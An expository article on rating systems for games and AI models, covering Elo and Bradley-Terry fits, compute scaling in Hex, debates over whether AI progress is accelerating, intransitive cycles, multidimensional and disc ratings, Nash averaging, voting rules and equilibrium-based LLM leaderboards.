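One way to give points a meaning outside the contest is to measure what it takes to gain them. Jones did this for compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, in a 2021 study of Hex. Jones trained the agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network improves by playing against itself, guided by a search through possible moves. Boards ranged from three by three to nine by nine, and networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and rated them from about 700 million games.

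For each board size, Jones then plotted the best rating at each amount of training compute. Each curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times as much compute adds about 500 points, whatever the board size. The minimum compute needed for perfect play increases sevenfold with each step in board size.

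Jones writes that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The measured slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute is 151 points per doubling, which is a win rate of 70% on the usual Elo scale. A win rate of exactly two-thirds would correspond to 400 points per tenfold increase. Jones offers a toy model as a possible explanation, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. This is the Bradley-Terry model with compute as the strength, so it predicts 400 points per tenfold increase. The measured slope implies that strength grew as compute to the power 1.25, somewhat faster than the toy model predicts.

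Jones also worried that circular results might have distorted the ratings, and rated every agent again from 64,000 games against a single top agent. The curves had the same shape but were noisier, and the slope was 600 points. The evidence for a straight line is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact slope. On the largest board, random and perfect play were about 2,000 points apart. The random player should win one game in 100,000 by the usual formula, although Jones writes one in a million. 64,000 games are too few to confirm either figure.

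An agent can also use compute while playing, by searching more positions before each move. On the nine-by-nine board, an agent trained with ten times more compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the playing compute, until the search was down to a single position. A rating therefore applies to a network with a given amount of search.

Later work extended the training result to other games. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago grows as a power of network size and of training compute. This is the same relationship as Jones's straight line, because a rating is the logarithm of a strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds Oware and Checkers. The power law holds fully in some games and only partly in others. These results all come from AlphaZero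 agents playing board games, so they don't show how much compute it takes to gain a point on a chatbot leaderboard.

Human working time is another candidate for the outside quantity. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating the time a task takes people as the task's strength. In the simplest version, a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a third of two-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length would be worth 120 points. The proposal is an alternative to assuming that every minute of a task carries the same risk of failure. According to the post, the two explain the data about equally well. They differ most on long tasks. The same model would complete one in 11 ten-hour tasks under the Bradley–Terry version and one in 1,024 under the constant-risk assumption.

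### Can ratings show that AI progress is speeding up?

Even if people agree on how much compute a 100-point gain takes, they can describe the same progress in very different ways. Suppose two developers start level with a fixed opponent, and Jones's slope holds without a ceiling. Each year, one developer's compute grows tenfold and the other's doubles.

| Year | Ratings above the fixed opponent | Rating gap | Win rates against that opponent | Difference in win rate |
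|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 and 151 | 349 | 94.7% and 70.4% | 24 percentage points |
| 2 | 1,000 and 301 | 699 | 99.7% and 85.0% | 15 percentage points |
| 3 | 1,500 and 452 | 1,048 | 99.98% and 93.1% | 7 percentage points |

The leader's advantage over the follower grows when measured in points but shrinks when measured in win rates. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that this gap eventually vanishes on any measure that has an upper limit and rises smoothly with compute. They add that researchers often choose metrics because they rank models correctly, which doesn't guarantee that the distances between scores are meaningful.

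The dispute over acceleration depends on those distances. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model in much the same way as Elo ratings. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain is in theory equally "impressive" anywhere on the index, and that a steeper slope means faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

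Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more carefully. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Three measures showed a speed-up, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

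Lewis objects that these measures can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. If a rating rises by 100 points every year, its graph is a straight line, while the graph of the corresponding strength is a curve that grows by 78% a year. Both graphs describe the same wins. Lewis accepts that ratings can measure the odds of winning, but objects to treating those odds as a measure of the underlying ability. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire her, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's "job Elo" therefore depends on the employer, even though her productivity is the same.

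Within one fixed contest, though, win rates do give some information about distances. If this year's model beats last year's 76% of the time, and last year's beat its predecessor 64% of the time, the latest step is larger under every difference-based model, whatever the link function. Playing best-of-three matches, or deciding half the games by coin flip, would change both percentages but not their order. The ratio between the steps depends more on the contest. With the coin flips, steps of 100 and 200 points become 49 and 92, so their ratio hardly changes, but steps of 400 and 800 become 151 and 186. A finding that progress was faster than last year is therefore more reliable than a finding that it was 90% faster.

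Neither claim is reliable if the contest changes over time. If models improve by a steady 70 points a year and the organisers switch from single games to best-of-three matches, the yearly gain rises to 106 points. Lewis suspects that something similar happened to the index around 2024, when many new benchmarks began to test multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released in 2024 or later separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch's model estimates each benchmark's sharpness and corrects for it, but the correction assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches. Lewis concedes that this pattern would also appear if the correction worked and progress really did speed up.

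The particular curve seems to matter less than the assumption that all benchmarks share it. Lewis cites a comparison from the paper behind the index, where a logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the scores and a straight line with its ends cut off explained 86.8%.

Epoch's appeal to "impressive" gains is harder to defend. By the same paper's estimate, capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet the earlier jump impressed many people more. Epoch suggested that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less striking, or that sparse data on the older models had skewed the estimate. But Epoch can't use people's impressions to give the index's unit its meaning and also dismiss them when they conflict with the index. It can defend the narrower claim that equal gains on the index mean equal changes in the log-odds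 of success on a given benchmark, to the extent that the statistical model fits. Running old and new models through one unchanged set of contests, with some hard enough to separate the newest models and some easy enough to separate the oldest, would test the speed-up without relying on impressions.

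## What happens when contestants beat one another in a circle?

Three programs play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, so each beats one opponent every time and loses to the other every time. Their total scores in a balanced tournament are equal, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal ratings and predicts 50% for every pair, even though the result of every game is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that Elo ratings can have no predictive power. More games wouldn't help, because equal ratings are already the best fit possible with one number per contestant.

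Most contests are not this extreme. They combine a ranking with some amount of circling, and it is possible to measure the two separately.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The method comes from combinatorial Hodge theory, which Jiang and colleagues applied to ranking in 2011. Balduzzi and colleagues use it on the win-rate matrix in three steps:

1. Replace every win rate with its log-odds.
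2. Average each contestant's log-odds over the whole pool, counting a zero for the contestant against itself. This average is its rating.
3. Subtract the rating differences from the log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic component.

Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 1.0, B beats C with log-odds of 1.0, and C beats A with log-odds of 0.4. These are win rates of 73%, 73% and 60%. A's rating is (0 + 1.0 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2, B's is (−1.0 + 0 + 1.0)/3 = 0, and C's is (0.4 − 1.0 + 0)/3 = −0.2.

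| Pair | Log-odds | Predicted by the ratings | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The same 0.8 remains on every pair. Adding the log-odds around the circle and dividing by three also gives this number, since the sum is 2.4. In a larger pool, a pair's cyclic component is the sum of the log-odds around every triangle that contains the pair, divided by the number of contestants.

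The ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original log-odds. The squared log-odds total 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.16 = 2.16, of which the ranking part contributes 0.24, or only 11%, and the cyclic part 1.92. The ranking also gets one of the three favourites wrong, since it predicts that A beats C 60% of the time when C actually wins 60% of their contests.

A Bradley-Terry fit would give slightly different ratings of 0.18, 0 and −0.18, because it matches each contestant's expected total wins to its actual total instead of averaging log-odds. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when there is no cyclic component. Averaging log-odds fails if one contestant wins every game against another, because the log-odds are then infinite.

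The name "cyclic component" is a little misleading, because the component measures every departure from additivity, including departures that a different link function might remove. It can be present even when no contestants beat one another in a circle. Hamilton and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that Elo ratings can depend on who plays whom, give an example with three players who use only rock and scissors. The first plays rock 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%, and a coin toss decides ties. The first player then beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the product rule gives 84.5% for the last pair, so a small cyclic component remains, making up 1.3% of the squared total.

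Noise also inflates the cyclic part. In a pool of 100 contestants, about 98% of the random error in the win rates goes into the cyclic part, because the ratings have few free parameters compared with the number of pairs. If the contestants' strengths have a standard deviation of 87 Elo points and there are no real cycles, the cyclic part will still appear to make up about 28% of the squared total with 20 games per pair, and about 7% with 100. In simulations, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair before their index of intransitivity, which compares the sizes of the two parts, settled close to its true value. They needed far fewer games to tell which part was larger.

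### Ratings that depend on the schedule

Elo's updating rule still works in a narrow sense when results have a cyclic component. Hamilton and colleagues prove that any fixed schedule connecting all the contestants has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. But that set can differ between schedules. They prove this using schedules in which only one chain of games links any two contestants. The ratings can then match the log-odds of every scheduled pair exactly, and the unscheduled pairs have no influence.

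The triangle above shows how much this can matter:

| Pairs that play | Final order | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 347 points |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 243 points |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 243 points |
| All three, equally often | A, B, C | 62 points |

Any of the three contestants in a circle can rank first, depending on which pair never meets, and playing more games on the same schedule would only make the ranking look more certain. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that with uneven matchmaking, Elo can put contestants in the wrong order even when the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out circles.

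Real schedules are rarely this sparse, but they are often uneven by design. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play one another at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. The platform's scheduler, described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), assigns fewer games to a pair of models once their order looks settled. Pairs rated within 40 points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. The scheduler saved 61.7% of the games overall. If the results had a large cyclic component, though, the ratings would depend partly on this stopping rule.

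The evidence for chess is somewhat reassuring. When Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models, it used 24% of the matches and produced nearly the same ranking as the full tournament, with a rank correlation of 0.997. They had no complete tournament for the other nine games. Their simulations could not reveal a problem with cycles because they gave each model one true skill.

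### Giving each contestant more than one number

To describe a circle, a model needs a term in which one contestant's traits interact with the other's. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that scoring each contestant on several skills and adding up the weighted scores doesn't help, because a weighted sum is still a single number.

Their multidimensional Elo keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a pair of coordinates, x and y, for each contestant:

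log-odds of A beating B = r_A − r_B + (x_A y_B − y_A x_B)

If we plot the contestants as points in a plane, the term in brackets favours A when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A, as seen from the origin. It is largest at a quarter turn. Placing A, B and C evenly around a circle of radius 0.96 makes the term 0.8 for each pair, and with ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 the model then fits all three win rates in the triangle exactly. More complicated patterns need more pairs of coordinates.

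Balduzzi and colleagues tried the simplest version on eight Go programs, seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a program called Zen. Three of the programs beat one another in a circle. One AlphaGo variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Result | Observed | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant beats policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
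| Policy variant beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. Across all eight programs, the richer model reduced the typical error in a win rate from about 11 percentage points to about 5, and the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, from 1.41 to 1.27. Some improvement was inevitable, because the richer model uses 24 numbers, three per program, to describe only 28 win rates. But the pattern in the table is hard to dismiss, because if each program has only one rating, no choice of ratings can get all three favourites right.

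The disc decomposition of Bertrand and colleagues drops the separate rating and gives each contestant two numbers, u and v:

log-odds of A beating B = u_A v_B − v_A u_B

If every v equals 1, this is the ordinary Elo formula. More generally, the contestants have a clear order if their points (u, v) all lie on one side of a line through the origin. If the points surround the origin, all the contestants can be arranged in a single circle in which each beats the next. Apart from borderline cases, one of these two always holds.

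When there is a clear order, one can choose the coordinates so that every v is positive. The formula then becomes

log-odds of A beating B = v_A v_B (s_A − s_B), where s = u/v

Bertrand and colleagues interpret s as strength and v as consistency, the tendency to beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones. If A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time, B collects the most wins in a balanced tournament. Elo therefore ranks B first, even though A is the favourite against everyone. The disc model can fit these results by making A the strongest but least consistent contestant, with strengths of 2.0, 1.05 and 0 for A, B and C, and consistencies of 0.1, 2.1 and 1.

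A sum of such components can reproduce any win-rate matrix without zeros or ones. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one component in the sum has a clear order, so a decomposition never gives competing rankings. A component with a clear order provides a list of positive numbers, the consistencies. If two components had clear orders, multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products would give a positive total. But the decomposition makes its components orthogonal, so that total must be zero.

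A decomposition can lack a ranking component even when the contestants have a clear order. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) construct a matrix in which no contestants beat one another in a circle, yet the decomposition consists of two cyclic components. They say such cases are rare. Each component is cyclic on its own, but their sum has a clear order, so a cyclic component does not prove that the contestants form a circle.

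### How much the extra numbers help

Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries of various win-rate matrices and used each model to predict them. On artificial matrices halfway between a pure Elo game and a pure circle, Elo's typical error was 19 percentage points. With one disc component the error was 18 points, and with two it was 5. Their figures for multidimensional Elo in this experiment match those of a different method to the last printed digit, which may be a copying mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which of the richer models is better.

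On matrices from actual games, the disc model improved predictions most in Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, and in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Adding components did not improve predictions in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues had no explanation for this. On randomly generated matrices, extra components made predictions worse because they fitted noise.

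Vadori and Savani counted how often the models picked the right favourite, in samples of up to 100 contestants:

| Game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Disc decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Hex (3×3) | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Quoridor (size 4) | 87% | 92% | 93% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar programs) | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Go (4×4) | 84% | 93% | 93% |
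| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Blotto | 77% | 94% | 95% |
| Blotto (5 units, 3 battlefields) | 71% | 99% | 99% |

These percentages appear to describe results the models were fitted to, and the richer models with three components use six or seven numbers per contestant where Elo uses one, so the percentages are best read as an upper limit on what the extra numbers can offer. In the small Blotto game, Elo misidentifies 29% of the favourites and the disc model 1%, but in tic-tac-toe and Hex there is little room to improve on Elo. Vadori and Savani also trained a neural network mainly to predict who beats whom rather than by how much, and it did at least as well as the disc model on all nine games.

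### How cyclic are real contests?

Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that many real games are shaped like a spinning top. In Vadori and Savani's summary, the top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the number of cycles at that level of skill. There are many cycles at medium skill, few at low skill and fewer still at high skill.

In a symmetric game, a perfect player at worst breaks even on average, so no opponent can beat it and it cannot be part of a circle. A player that loses to everyone cannot be part of one either. Players between these extremes can be mediocre in many different ways, and a program may be able to exploit one opponent's mistakes but not another's.

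A sample of 20 programs from DeepMind's AlphaStar project, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, roughly fits this picture. Vadori and Savani found seven programs at the top that could be ranked in order, then 12 that beat one another in a circle, and one that lost to all the others.

The length of a circle is a poor measure of how cyclic a game is. In a perfect ranking of 50 programs, a single upset in which the last program beats the first puts all 50 on one circle, while the other 1,224 pairs still follow the ranking. In most of the samples behind the table above, one circle ran through every contestant, and Elo still picked the right favourite most of the time. Vadori and Savani's rating method gives every contestant on a circle the same rating, so it would discard the whole ranking of 50 because of one upset, while the Elo ratings would hardly change.

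Human chess seems to have little circling, at least among strong players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games from the chess site Lichess, in which players rated at least 2400 met players rated at least 2200. Among pairs with more than 80 games against each other, the main component had a clear order. The order was less clear in 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games between people, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Both findings concern only the largest component, so smaller components could still be cyclic. The chess sample also comes from the upper part of the skill range, where the spinning-top picture predicts few cycles, so it is weak evidence about average players. Chess programs may also differ from people. Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Oliveira and colleagues, in which the Bradley-Terry model fitted matches between about 200 chess programs poorly.

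For language models, the evidence is thinner. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had models play one another at five board games and found many loops in every game except chess, some including nearly all the models. The paper takes this as a sign that each model has its own strengths. But it decided each pairing by the best of three games, which leaves a lot to chance. If A beats B and B beats C in 60% of single games each, and A beats C in 69%, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, best-of-three results will form a loop 19% of the time. A pool of closely matched models would therefore produce plenty of loops without any cyclic component. More games per pair would show which loops persist.

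Game Arena has far more data, with 147,015 games between 39 models, but Plomecka and colleagues combine all ten games in a single Bradley-Terry fit. They acknowledge that this assumes each model has one transitive strength across games, and they leave statistical models that relax this assumption to future work. But their results show that models are strong at different games. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings of 247 and 243. Opus 5 beat Sol in every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker games.

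Differences like these can create a circle in the combined results even if each game has a clear order, just as pooling judges with different rankings can. It is not known whether this happens among the 39 models, but the overall ranking is fairly stable. When Plomecka and colleagues combined the games in six other ways, only about 3% to 4% of pairs changed order.

When an AI judges the contests, circles may also arise because the judge contradicts itself. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines this problem.

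### When one number predicts better

Cycles alone don't justify a richer model, since every extra number has to be estimated from noisy results. Tang and colleagues divide a rating system's total prediction error into two parts. One is the error that would remain with the best fixed ratings, chosen in hindsight. The other, called regret, is the extra error from having to learn the ratings along the way. A richer model reduces the first part but usually increases the second.

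The comparison used eight large collections of results, and each rating system had to predict the next result from the earlier ones. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill give each contestant a one-number rating, and Glicko and TrueSkill also track how uncertain that rating is. The vector system works like the disc decomposition and gives each contestant several numbers. The figures are average log losses, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.6931.

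| Contest | Games per contestant | Elo | Best one-number system | Vector system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 |
| Renju (five in a row) | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 |
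| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 |

Tang and colleagues report that statistical tests reject the Bradley-Terry model in all eight datasets. A one-number system still predicts best in seven of them. The vector system narrowly beats plain Elo in chess and Go, but TrueSkill beats both systems there. Rejecting the model doesn't establish that there are cycles, because changes in skill over time or a wrong link function could also make the model fit poorly.

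Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to sparse data. In simulations with 100,000 games, Elo predicted well among 1,000 players with about 200 games each, even though the true win rates did not follow the Bradley-Terry model. With only 100 players and about 2,000 games each, the richer models could predict better than Elo. When players' strengths changed over time and matchmaking was uneven, Elo still did reasonably well, while the vector system became much worse.

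Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, however. Chatbot Arena has about 181 votes per pair of models on average and Hearthstone has about 178 games per pair, but the vector system clearly predicts better than Elo only in Hearthstone. A more likely reason is that the contestants in Hearthstone, a collectible card game, are types of deck, and some types are good against particular others. Chatbots whose answers people compare apparently have much less of this structure, or else the votes are too noisy or too unevenly spread to reveal it. Even in Hearthstone, the gain is small. The vector system improves on a coin flip by 0.0084 and Elo does so by 0.0033, so both leave most of the uncertainty.

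Estimating a pair's cyclic component from that pair's results alone reduces the expected squared error only if the component is larger than the standard error of the observed log-odds. After n games between evenly matched contestants, the log-odds have a variance of about 4/n, so the component must exceed roughly 2/√n. That is about 78 Elo points after 20 games and 26 after 180. Multidimensional Elo and the disc decomposition pool results across pairs, so they can detect smaller components if the same pattern runs through many pairs.

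A single rating can also predict well on average over thousands of ordinary pairs and still be badly wrong about a few. Among the Go programs, for example, Elo gave Zen a 33% chance of beating a program that won every game against it. The safest way to find out which of two particular systems will win is to have them play each other.

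## Does a rating depend on who else is rated?

Adding or removing a contestant can reverse the order of two others, even if their play hasn't changed. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this can happen only through noise, because the true gap between two contestants is the same in every pool. When the model doesn't fit, the ratings are a compromise between conflicting results, and that compromise depends on who is in the pool.

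### A favourite in second place

Bertrand and colleagues show how Elo can misrank players, using a family of games in which A has the same win rate against B and C. Suppose A beats each of them 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Elo puts A second, behind B, even though A is the favourite against both. Bertrand and colleagues' disc model can correctly rank A first.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total score | Elo rating |
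|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | +26 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 | +103 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 | −129 |

In a balanced tournament, B comes first because it has the highest total score. The ratings imply that B beats A 61% of the time, but A wins 55% of their games. If C leaves, A leads B by 35 points, a shift of 112 points in A's favor even though A and B haven't played another game.

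More generally, if A beats each of B and C with probability g, and B beats C with probability d, A's total is 2g and B's is 1 − g + d. B comes first whenever d is greater than 3g − 1. When A wins 55% of its games, B has to beat C more than 65% of the time to come first. When A wins 60%, B has to beat C more than 80% of the time, and once A wins two-thirds of its games, no result between B and C can put B ahead.

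Whether B's first place is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. B wins 70% of its games in this pool and A only 55%, so a tournament organiser could reasonably give B the prize. But anyone who uses the ratings to predict a game between A and B will wrongly favour B. A pool of AI models is usually whatever companies happened to submit, so there is no special reason to care about a model's average result against that pool.

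Strong stochastic transitivity rules out such reversals in a balanced tournament, but the gap between two contestants can still depend on the pool.

### Copies of the same contestant

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each contestant and every pair playing equally often, the fitted ratings put A 221 points above C and predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the paper reports a gap of only 98 points and a predicted win rate of 63%. (If every pair plays equally often, the figures are 88 points and 62%, so the paper's fitting procedure may have differed slightly.) As the number of copies of B grows, the gap approaches 49 points.

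This happens because A now plays ten games against a copy of B for every game against C. The fit has to match A's and C's results against B closely, and it calculates the gap between A and C by adding the small gaps between A and B and between B and C. A's unusual success against C therefore hardly affects the ratings any more.

Adding copies of a system can also change the ranking. In the example with the misplaced favourite, A draws level with B once there are seven copies of B, and an eighth puts A first. Copies of C have the opposite effect, because B beats C far more often than A does. As more are added, B's lead over A would approach 477 points. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a developer could inflate its system's rating by filling the pool with copies of an opponent that the system beats.

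A laboratory can create the same situation unintentionally. Lanctot and colleagues note that near-duplicates arise simply from testing variations in a system's design. Ten variants of one model usually share most of their training, so they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. If a rival's model does badly against that style, the same weakness counts against its rating ten times. How much the copies distort the ratings depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits, and they change nothing when it holds. Publishing only the best of several privately tested variants is a separate problem.

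### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating that copies cannot affect. It comes from an imaginary game between two evaluators:

1. Replace every win rate with its log-odds.
2. Each evaluator picks a contestant without seeing the other's pick. An evaluator may pick at random, with any probabilities it likes. Its payoff is the log-odds of its contestant beating the other's.
3. Find probabilities that guarantee an evaluator at least an even result on average, whatever the other evaluator does. If both use them, neither can gain by changing, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.
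4. If several sets of probabilities qualify, choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly.
5. Rate each contestant by its average log-odds against an opponent drawn with these probabilities.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Averaging log-odds over the pool gives all three the same rating. But adding a second copy of C raises B to 200 points above the average and lowers A to 200 below it, because B now has two easy opponents and A has two hard ones.

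Under Nash averaging, A, B and C each start with a weight of one third. After the copy of C is added, A and B keep their thirds, and the two copies of C get a sixth each. Every rating is zero before and after. The ratings stay the same because the two copies do equally well against everyone, so splitting C's third between them changes no payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues prove in general that adding copies doesn't change the ratings.

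In the example with the misplaced favourite, Nash averaging puts all the weight on A, because any other weighting loses to A on average. A's rating is zero, and B and C are each rated 35 points lower because each wins 45% of its games against A. The method correctly ranks A first but ranks B and C as equals, although B beats C 95% of the time.

### What invariance to copies costs

That tie happens because only results against contestants with positive weight affect the ratings. If one contestant beats everybody, the method ignores every game between the others, which can leave little evidence for ranking them. After 100 games per pair in this example, C would rank above B by chance roughly three times in ten, even though B would have won about 95 of its games against C.

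A small change in the data can also make the ratings jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a circle and are all rated zero. If A has the slightest edge instead, all the weight moves to A, and B drops to 261 points below A while C stays almost level with A. This example comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who acknowledge the jump. They prove only that a mixture of contestants that is unbeatable on average remains nearly unbeatable after a small change in the data.

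Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks. One evaluator picks agents, and the other picks the tasks on which those agents score worst. On 54 Atari video games, Balduzzi and colleagues found that humans tied with the best programs, and concluded that the usual average had exaggerated the programs' success because it included many games that suit them.

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight programs, and only four of the 54 games received any weight. When they added human players and a program that moves at random, four games again received all the weight, but only one of them was among the original four. On AgentBench, a test of language models on eight practical tasks, 86.5% of the weight fell on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. As a result, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

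Choosing the hardest tasks makes sense for a worst-case guarantee, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use, where nobody picks tasks because the model does badly on them. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently.

### Ranking by vote

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation as an election. Each task or game is a voter that ranks the contestants, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Scores on different tasks don't need a common unit, because each vote records only an order.

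A contestant that wins a majority against every other contestant is called a Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet winner in the example with the misplaced favourite. Some rules always put such a contestant first, but others, such as the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, do not. Lanctot and colleagues compare the rules on three properties:

| Voting rule | Puts a Condorcet winner first | Unaffected by copies of a contestant | Keeps the winner when two groups of voters who agree on it merge |
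|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No rule that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoid the conflict by returning probabilities. They use the same imaginary game as Nash averaging, but the payoff is the margin of votes between two contestants instead of the log-odds. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and play the game again among the rest.

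On the example, this repeated version ranks A first, B second and C third, which agrees with all three head-to-head results. But the distances between levels don't reflect the win rates. A is one level above B, and B is one level above C, even though A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. An evaluator who wants to forecast how often A beats B still needs the win-rate matrix.

Some voting rules can predict finishing orders better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues tested several on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. They ranked the players using most of the games, then used the rankings to predict the finishing orders in the rest. The Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents a contestant beats by majority, made significantly fewer errors than Elo, as did two versions of approval voting. The Borda count did significantly worse than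 Elo. The data included only about four games per player, so the result may not carry over to leaderboards with thousands of votes for each model.

### Letting prompts compete as well

A chatbot leaderboard can contain copies of prompts as well as copies of models. If thousands of users submit nearly the same coding question, a model that answers it well collects thousands of wins. Two papers from Google DeepMind treat evaluation as a three-player game. Two players each pick a model and want theirs to do better, while the third picks a prompt or task and scores higher the further apart the two models' results are.

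*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws two models and a task from a joint distribution, and no player could gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always picks that model instead of following the mediator, so it is always zero or negative.

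Games usually have many such equilibria, so the method selects the one in which players lose the most by deviating. It makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this limit, and repeats the step for the remaining choices. Adding a copy only repeats an existing condition, so the ratings don't change. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist and are unique, and that a model at least as good as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. With only two players and no tasks, the ratings match those of Nash averaging apart from a constant, so B and C would still tie in the example above.

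Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from August 2024 on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with its own strengths. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The tie is a fair description if one doesn't decide which tasks matter more, but a user who mostly writes code will learn more from the coding results.

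Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how ratings change when someone adds many prompts chosen to lower a model's rating. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Elo and their equilibrium ratings initially gave similar rankings, with a few models one or two places apart. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even after 500.

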